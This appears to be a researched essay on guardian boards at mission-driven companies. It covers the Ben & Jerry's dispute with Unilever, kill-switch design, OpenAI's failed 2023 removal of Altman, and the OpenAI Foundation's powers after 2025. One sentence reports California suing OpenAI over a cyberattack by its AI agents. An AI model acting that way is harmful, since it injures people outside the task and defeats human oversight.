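On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the former directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that the merger agreement did not let them sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments.

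Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen said the appointments were improper and would undermine the social mission (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The foundation had already warned that its operations were at risk, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

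Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, alleging they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum says she was abusive to colleagues, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

These events complicate Fried and Reiter's description of the independent directors as "fully insulated" from investors, since a new owner removed them by changing the bylaws. Writing in May 2026, Fried and Reiter answered that the directors were challenging the move in court and that everyone had treated them as irremovable for more than four years. The August ruling weakens that answer, though it lets part of the challenge continue. Before the removals, Van den Hoek had judged the reserved board seats "surprisingly resilient".

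The Ben & Jerry's directors could start a public fight, but they didn't control the staff or most of the money and had only a limited right to sue. The owner won when the mission became expensive. The case therefore also supports the older prediction that guardians will be too weak.

### The trade-off in a kill switch

A kill switch lets a large majority of shareholders end the guardians' power. Anthropic has one. Fried told Gioino that the threat of dismissal would make guardians back down when investors strongly objected. He thought they could still push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". He acknowledged that no one has tested this.

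The weakness of a kill switch is that investors feel their own losses more directly than the harm that outsiders avoid. Suppose shareholders will tolerate a loss of up to $5 billion before they remove the guardians. With invented figures, three decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Cost to investors | Harm outsiders avoid | Do shareholders remove the guardians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap precaution | $1 billion | $4 billion | No |
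| A pointless public stand | $10 billion | None | Yes |
| A justified halt | $10 billion | $100 billion | Yes |

The kill switch prevents justified halts as well as pointless stands, because both cost investors the same amount. Guardians who foresee this may not attempt either.

Fried and Reiter reply that shareholders probably wouldn't use the switch if humanity were actually in danger, and might also fear public criticism or government intervention. This is partly convincing, because some shareholders, such as pension funds that own shares in thousands of companies, would lose heavily in a global disaster. But guardians would rarely be certain of the danger. If they halted a model that had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, shareholders who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly consider the halt unreasonable.

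A kill switch can help a company raise money too, because investors may refuse to fund it, or pay less for its shares, if they can never remove guardians who behave badly. The switch also protects against successors whom the founders would not have chosen.

The effect of a power to remove the guardians depends on how large a majority it requires. If removal takes 60% of the votes, a few large funds may be able to organise it. If it takes 90%, anyone with slightly more than 10% can block it, including founders who might protect the guardians only when they agree with them. A company could also delay removal by six months, so that a safety halt would outlast investors' initial anger, or let a court decide whether the guardians had acted in good faith. Either change would make it harder to punish guardians for a justified halt, but investors would have to put up with a reckless halt for longer.

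Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians without a kill switch. Some founders may prefer no guardians at all. Gioino reports that the companies started by Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two senior figures who left OpenAI, did not adopt guardians.

### How far the lesson applies to AI

Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail. Even if they were a random sample, two failures out of three would be compatible with a true failure rate between 9% and 99% (the standard 95% confidence interval). The record also looks different when measured in years, because the three companies have had guardians for about 35 years in total, including two decades at Ben & Jerry's without an open fight. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they reasonably warn that a structure may work for years before it breaks down.

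OpenAI is also a disputed example, because people disagree about whether its directors fired Sam Altman over safety, honesty or personal conflicts. Fried and Reiter say the motive doesn't matter because the result was the same. But it matters to anyone designing a board, because if the directors had just stopped trusting Altman, an ordinary board might also have fired him, and the case would be weaker evidence of the dangers of a mission. Altman's quick return also fits the prediction that guardians will be too weak.

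Outsiders can lose far more from a failure of oversight at an AI company than at an ice cream company. If Ben & Jerry's directors had never raised the licence issue, the ice cream would not have endangered anyone. If an AI company's guardians miss a serious danger, people with no shares in the company could die. It may therefore be worth accepting several expensive false alarms to prevent one disaster. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this difference and say they don't know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society. Their paper gives much stronger reasons to think such guardians are risky for investors than to think the public would be better off without them.

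### Will rivals take the business that guardians refuse?

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies can do much good, because companies without guardians will quickly take any profitable business the guardians give up. Engineers may also leave and take an abandoned project with them. There is some evidence that competition already weakens restraint. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had released one at least as good.

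The benefit of refusing business depends on what replaces it:

harm prevented = harm from the company's own product − extra harm from rivals' replacements

For example, guardians might block a product that would cause 100 units of harm. If rivals replace 90% of it with equally risky products, the guardians prevent only 10 units of harm, while their investors lose all the revenue. If the rivals' products are also 20% more dangerous, they cause 108 units of harm, 8 more than the blocked product would have caused.

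This argument is weaker when the company is well ahead. If no rival can build a similar product for nine months, a halt gives others nine months to fix vulnerable software or prepare in other ways. Fried and Reiter partly accept this point, saying that the public gains less from slowing OpenAI now that its competitors have caught up.

A refusal may also influence regulators and rivals. When a company gives up billions because of a specific danger, regulators have more reason to believe the danger is real, and rivals may find it harder to defend their own release. But rivals could just as easily see a gap in the market, and the three cases provide little evidence either way.

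Some dangers come from inside the company, and if guardians stop them, rivals can't cause the same harm instead. If guardians stopped a chief executive from seizing power with the company's AI, they would prevent harm whatever competitors were selling. They would also prevent harm by stopping the company from running a dangerous system internally, provided that no rival was running a similar one.

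However, Fried and Reiter's objection is hard to answer for products that many companies can make. They advise regulators not to count on most companies installing guardians voluntarily. A safety law binding every company would address the problem more directly.

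## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

OpenAI's directors had far more power than those of Ben & Jerry's. They controlled the whole business, including its money and staff, and no investor could vote them out. On Friday 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By late Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors responsible were leaving the board. They reversed the decision after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which the directors could not stop them from doing. No court or regulator had forced the board to back down.

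### Who controlled OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 the directors moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary was "capped-profit", meaning that investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

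The nonprofit's board had full legal control of the subsidiary. Fried and Reiter found that the directors' only obligation was apparently to pursue the mission, and every investor was warned to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The independent directors held no shares in the business, according to OpenAI (2023).

Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board. Its influence came from contracts, which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's supercomputers and had a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology. It could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and take part in major decisions that affected sales of the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Microsoft still had a lot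 to lose under the profit cap. In January 2023 its president projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment, GeekWire reported.

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Removing Altman took four votes, so without Brockman's, Sutskever and all three outsiders had to vote for it. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of sworn questioning in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several other directors left.

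### From Friday to Tuesday

Around noon on Friday, the four directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft found out only minutes before the public did. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chair, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

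The dismissal also put a large payout at risk. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected the sale to collapse or the price to fall. By Saturday night the sale "appeared safe", because staff were working to bring Altman back.

That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy about it but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

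On Sunday, Altman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The directors refused to back down and replaced Murati, who had been pushing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Later that day, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) said he looked forward to working with Shear and announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

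By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow the two men, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The employees demanded that the whole board reinstate both men and resign. They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their decision, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. The other three directors held out, apparently ready to test whether the staff would leave.

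Their second interim chief executive, Shear, did not support them for long either. He threatened to resign unless they produced evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday the directors gave in. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new members joined him. Altman became chief executive again but did not get a board seat until March 2024. Microsoft gained an observer on the board. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the employee share sale, worth up to $1 billion, was again set to go ahead.

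### Why did the directors dismiss Altman?

The former directors say they no longer believed what Altman told them. Toner testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than any single thing (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Murati, who had worked closely with Altman, testified that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Altman denied being dishonest.

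An outside review supported the directors' account of their motives. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and it ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as causes.

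WilmerHale conducted its review for a committee of the new board, and the committee used the findings to endorse Altman. Shivon Zilis, a former director who appeared at the trial with Musk's lawyers, complained that the public had not learned what happened. But the firm also judged that the old board had described its reasons accurately on the day of the dismissal, and the new chair, Bret Taylor, told reporters that the old board's directors had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

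The directors had weaker written evidence than their conviction suggested. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had spoken to several other people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him. One passage alleged that Altman had lied about an internal safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said that in hindsight he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed it, and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

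None of this shows that the allegations were false. Toner and McCauley also relied on their own dealings with Altman, and Sutskever had reasons to protect OpenAI when he testified, including a stake he still owned that was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But the file the directors had when they accused Altman of dishonesty relied heavily on one executive, who soon sided with Altman.

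WilmerHale's findings count against the popular theory that the board was trying to stop a dangerous product. It is still plausible that the directors' distrust of Altman was partly about safety. Sutskever also wrote in the memo that Altman had created an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people). McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on leaders keeping the board informed, and that the stakes for safety were about to rise, according to Piedmont Exedra. If directors cannot trust a chief executive's reports, they cannot tell whether the company's safety reviews are working.

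Personal conflict may also have played a part. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he told Altman he supported removing her. Nadella, who could not get a clear explanation from the board, suspected "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A feud over Toner's seat could explain her opposition to Altman but not Sutskever's.

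### What the directors could do and what they could not withstand

The directors had a strong legal position. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct did not require them to dismiss him. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Some investors considered suing, but they had invested in a company that openly ranked its mission above their returns. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors were a majority of the four-member board, so on Tuesday morning they could lawfully have refused every demand.

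The directors controlled the company but could not make its employees stay. If everyone who signed the letter had left, OpenAI would have had 23 employees. Microsoft would still have had its supercomputers and its licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that Microsoft's position would not simply have disappeared if OpenAI had collapsed.

The directors' safety mission also gave them a reason to hesitate. Executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, because a board that will never risk the company cannot put anything above its survival. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which he would agree, but he did not consider this one of them.

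If OpenAI had closed, much of its research would probably have continued at Microsoft, under directors elected by ordinary shareholders. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said she signed the letter because she expected staff to end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, Sarkari Forms reported. The threat to leave therefore put pressure on people who cared only about the mission as well as on those who cared about money.

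### Which pressures decided the outcome?

The staff's threat to quit was decisive, and Microsoft's job offer made it believable. The offer let employees imagine moving together, under Altman, with plenty of computing power. Without it, they could still have found work, since rivals were trying to recruit them and the chief executive of Salesforce offered to match their pay, but they would have scattered among many companies. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them.

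Microsoft did not need Altman back at OpenAI. It publicly supported the company under Murati and then Shear, and Nadella said Microsoft would benefit wherever Altman worked. He testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. But by protecting itself against every outcome, Microsoft made it much easier for employees to leave. It also gained some influence over the new board. Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about possible directors, and he objected to two with ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in 2024. Nadella said the board had been free to ignore him.

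The share sale gave employees a strong financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal put the sale at risk just weeks before they expected to be paid. If employees alone had sold the full $1 billion of stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The real average would have been lower because investors could sell too, and individual amounts would have varied because some employees owned much more stock than others.

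Nobody knows how many employees signed for that reason. Some admired Altman, some resented the board's silence and others feared a collapse. Employees were also under pressure to conform, and Sutskever himself changed his position after staff had pressed him for much of the weekend. Signing was also much easier than leaving, because employees could threaten to go "imminently" unless the board met their demands without having to resign. The directors gave in before the threat was tested, so nobody knows how many would have left. The letter is therefore an uncertain guide to how employees would vote on a question of safety.

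Investors' legal threats probably mattered less, because the investors had a weak case and a lawsuit would have taken far longer than a weekend. Thrive had more useful leverage as leader of the share sale.

### Would better preparation have changed the result?

The failed dismissal may have left OpenAI with weaker oversight than if the directors had done nothing. Fried told Gioino that the directors had achieved "the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". Altman stayed, and the directors most worried about safety left. Sutskever and Murati later left the company too, and OpenAI disbanded the team that Sutskever had called its most important for the long term. However, Sutskever said he left because he had a big new idea that suited a new company better, so the dismissal is not the only explanation for these departures.

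The directors had prepared badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, notice to key partners or a chance for Altman to respond. The directors expected the dismissal to reduce management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

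Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. A long inquiry would have alerted Altman, who had the loyalty of much of the staff and could have organised them before the board voted.

The directors could have reduced this risk by putting Altman on paid leave while outside lawyers investigated. Employees might still have revolted, but they would have known when to expect the findings and had less reason to think the decision arbitrary. The directors could also have published a few specific, checked examples of what Altman had kept from them. Nadella, Shear and the employees asked for reasons and did not get them. Even so, a careful inquiry might not have produced a persuasive case for removing Altman, since WilmerHale investigated for about three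 months and concluded that he did not have to go.

A successor whom employees respected and who had agreed beforehand to defend the decision might have helped more. The directors chose Murati because she already led research, products and safety, but they apparently did not make sure she would stay if Altman's supporters rebelled. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet within days she wanted him back. She testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process. Shear had no such history with Altman, but he was a stranger to the staff and wanted evidence too.

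The directors also needed support among senior researchers. Speaking to a few in advance would have risked a leak, but it would also have shown the directors how strongly people felt. If several team leaders had promised to stay, other employees would have had someone to follow besides Altman. If the directors had called Nadella a day earlier, he might have warned Altman, or he might have agreed not to hire OpenAI's staff in return for a stable partnership. The directors could have reduced the financial pressure by waiting a month or so for the share sale to close.

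Together these steps would have given the board a reasonable chance of replacing a chief executive it distrusted. Other boards replace chief executives, and employees and investors need not lose much money if the business carries on. Stopping a profitable model for safety reasons would be harder. A clear reason and a respected successor would still help, but employees would expect their shares to lose value for as long as the halt lasted, and Microsoft or another rival could offer them jobs doing the same work.

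## What control does the OpenAI Foundation hold since the 2025 restructuring?

OpenAI's nonprofit kept its legal powers after Altman returned in November 2023, but within a year the company was planning to take them away. The attorneys general of Delaware and California resisted. Under the settlement they reached in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses every director of the company and can replace the whole board. However, most of the people who would have to vote for replacing the board also sit on it.

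### The plan to end nonprofit control

By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI wanted to offer investors ordinary shares instead of stakes with capped profits. News of the plan led Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to open a review on 9 October. That December OpenAI published an outline under which the business would become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would give up control in return for shares, then spend its wealth on causes such as health care, education and science.

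SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in March 2025. The terms allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, 12 former employees asked a federal court to hear their argument that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission. Other former staff, law professors and AI researchers signed an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. They argued mainly that no amount of money could make up for losing control, because a charity without control, however wealthy, could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

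OpenAI and its investors had been ready to end the nonprofit's mission-based control of the company, but in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. Later that month, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings's office is praising its own work, but the account is believable because OpenAI needed the restructuring to go through and either official could have asked a court to block it.

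But they let OpenAI abolish the profit caps, the newsletter Obsolete reported on the day of the approval. If an early investor had put in $10 million with returns capped at 100 times that sum, and the stake grew to $3 billion, the old rules would have given the investor $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. Now the investor keeps the full $3 billion. The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps in exchange for a fixed share of the company, which it can start spending sooner.

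### A stake worth more if OpenAI grows

When the conversion closed on 28 October 2025, the foundation received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

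By September 2026 the foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the 2025 open letter. The foundation said in March that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is about 0.5% of its wealth, whereas American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% a year.

OpenAI says the stake and the warrant align long-term incentives "around impact and growth". The goal of growth could conflict with the foundation's oversight role, because the foundation may have to slow the company down. If a safety halt cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $20 billion on paper, 20 times its planned spending for the year. Bosch avoids this conflict by giving votes and dividends to different bodies.

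The foundation could also lose shares under Altman's proposal for a 5% public stake in leading AI companies. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained whose shares it would hand over. If all of them came from the foundation, its stake would fall from 26% to 21%.

The OpenAI Foundation's power to choose directors comes from a separate share class, Class N, which only the foundation holds, so it does not depend on the size of the foundation's stake. If OpenAI sold new shares equal to a quarter of its existing shares, the foundation's stake would drop from 26% to about 21%, but it would still appoint the whole board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, could lose its majority if the drugmaker issued enough new voting shares.

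### The foundation's powers

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the conversion, is the most detailed public record of the foundation's powers.

| Power | What the foundation can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Appoint and remove every member of the company's board | Lasts only while the foundation holds the Class N shares |
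| Major changes | Refuse a new mission, a sale of the company or its main assets, or, with some exceptions, new shares that vote on directors | The foundation is free to consent |
| Safety | Approve company actions on safety and security, and halt a release through its Safety and Security Committee | The contract that defines this power is not public |
| Resources | Obtain staff, research and technology from the company without charge, and settle any dispute over how much it needs | Covers only what the foundation reasonably requires |

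Only the foundation can appoint directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not make that power exclusive, so other shareholders might be able to remove a director too. The foundation would still choose the replacement.

The company's charter also changes what directors may consider. On safety and security, they must set aside the usual balancing duty and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In deciding whether to delay the hypothetical product by six months, they must ignore the $3 billion the delay would cost shareholders, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh against the danger.

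Directors could easily get around this rule in two ways. They could treat the launch as an ordinary commercial matter, since OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue. They could also argue sincerely that an early launch serves the mission, because the revenue pays for safety research and keeps less careful rivals from taking the lead. On that argument, the $3 billion would count as a means of helping humanity. A judge would find it hard to establish that a director who reasoned this way was really thinking about the share price.

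On questions unrelated to safety, the company's directors have more freedom to pursue profit than they did before 2025. The company will also need more revenue to meet its new obligations. As part of the restructuring, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025).

### What can the attorneys general enforce?

California's memorandum is a contract with no end date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. If OpenAI broke a promise, Bonta or a successor could take the foundation to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had supplied accurate and complete information, and he reserved all other rights.

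The foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a new company mission, a serious weakening of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days begin only once the notice includes all the important facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review it at the foundation's expense. Senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year.

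The foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N shares, and several of OpenAI's promises would lapse if it did. An attorney general who objected would have no veto, only three weeks' notice in which to persuade the foundation to keep the shares or find legal grounds to stop it. Ordinary charity law might provide those grounds, because California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and a charity should not give away control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars for nothing. But the foundation would have a better defence if it were well paid for that control.

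Delaware's protection is similar. Jennings attached conditions to her decision not to object to the restructuring, including advance notice of significant governance changes. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". This gives her a clear right to act for the public, which people harmed by an ordinary public benefit corporation lack.

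Both officials have more to enforce than Denmark's foundation authority, which supervises charters that rarely mention the public's safety. But they are elected, and their successors may care less about AI or agree to loosen the terms. California has shown that it is willing to sue OpenAI, as it did in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents.

Outsiders can check few of the promises. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring, reviewed 20 of them in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight others, mostly because it had no evidence either way. It judged three potentially breached, including the rule on safety decisions, and the remaining four incomplete, uncertain or not yet due. The group is not a neutral judge, but it gave OpenAI credit on several points. At the time of the review, OpenAI had not published the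 first annual report on its mission that the memorandum requires.

### Nine people on both boards

In June 2026 the foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on the company's board: Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In July, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

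In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a voting director. He led OpenAI's research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano has also joined the safety committee and is a nonvoting observer on the company's board. In his government role he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all evaluations of AI models.

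Christiano is a strong appointment by most measures. He knows the technology, has warned for years about catastrophic risks from AI and does not owe his career to OpenAI's current managers. But he has only one vote. If nobody has left since June, the foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to replace that board for ignoring a serious danger, they would need six votes, so at least four of the other nine directors would have to vote with them to dismiss their colleagues, and possibly themselves. Denmark's failed savings banks had a similar weakness.

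The two states described the required change differently. Delaware wanted the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment met that condition. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, in addition to Kolter. OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to serving only on the foundation's board. Read literally, this means someone would leave the company's board. OpenAI added a new person instead, so the number of people on both boards did not fall. California could reasonably accept this, since a newcomer who never served on the company's board may be more independent than a director who has just left it, though adding a newcomer does less to separate the two boards.

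OpenAI says shared directors avoid "fragmented governance". Sharing directors also addresses a weakness of the old board, whose members learned too little about the business. Someone who sits on both boards hears about a product before the public does. But Kolter gets the same papers as the company's directors and can attend all their meetings, though he can't vote, which suggests that the foundation could stay informed with far fewer shared directors.

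Formally, the foundation's directors choose their own successors. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. This is slightly overstated, because D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and stayed on the board. But Altman helped negotiate who would replace the directors who left, and the replacements then helped choose the others. Investors do not pick the foundation's directors, but there is little sign that anyone independent of the chief executive does either.

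The foundation also seems to lack staff to oversee the company. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain found people working on grants and general operations but no public evidence of anyone assigned to oversight. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Taylor, who chairs the foundation, described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the foundation has no obligation to conduct, but the description is still odd because the foundation's most important duty is to oversee the company.

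### Why did Musk lose?

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Michigan Public (2026), a victory could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion, which would have gone to the foundation. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company.

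On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that a claim for breach of charitable trust has a three-year time limit. Musk sued in August 2024, so he could not rely on a breach he had known about before August 2021. OpenAI argued that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

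The jury in Musk's lawsuit stopped at the first question on the verdict form and never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, was therefore wrong to say it had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, fairly said that the central question remained unanswered, but his belief that Musk would otherwise have won is also untested.

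Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Winning would be difficult, because what he knew and when are questions of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's findings on them.

The case leaves donors in a weak position. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's money came with no conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. The jury did not need to decide this, and another donor may face the same argument. A donor who has a claim must act quickly, but a mission can weaken through small steps over many years. By the time the damage is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the first steps.

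Attorneys general can act without having donated. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring most cases of this kind, far longer than Musk had. The memorandum with California states that it does not affect anyone's rights in other litigation, so neither that deal nor the verdict against Musk settles what a court would decide if the state accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. The judge refused Musk's earlier request to stop OpenAI, which he had made partly because the attorneys general had not approved its plans, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026).

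Another drawback of private enforcement is that those most able to pay for a lawsuit of this size are often competitors. Musk owns a rival AI company, xAI, which would have benefited from a ruling that dismantled OpenAI's business. His claims could still be true, but a judge or jury has good reason to wonder whether a competitor wants to rescue the charity or cripple the business. Officials have fewer such conflicts, but they may decline to act for political reasons, and nobody else can easily take their place.

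### Is the mission safer than it was?

Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar at UCLA, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly handing out grants, with little meaningful control over the business. But she worries that so many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker.

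Fried thinks the settlement improves little on the old structure. He told Gioino that the foundation's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Investors still have no kill switch. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI tried to curb its guardians in 2025 but found this difficult because it had begun as a nonprofit under state supervision. Fried does not expect the current directors to do anything reckless soon, but he worries that their successors could be very different people, as happened at Ben & Jerry's.

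Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, but this is only a partial counterexample because he was reinstated within days.

Aprill and Fried can both be right. The foundation has far more power than it would have had under the 2024 plan, and investors have no direct way to end it. For now, Weissman's objection matters more for the public, because the directors' ties to the company make them unlikely to use their strongest powers against it. Fried's objection would become more important if most of the foundation's directors came from outside the company.

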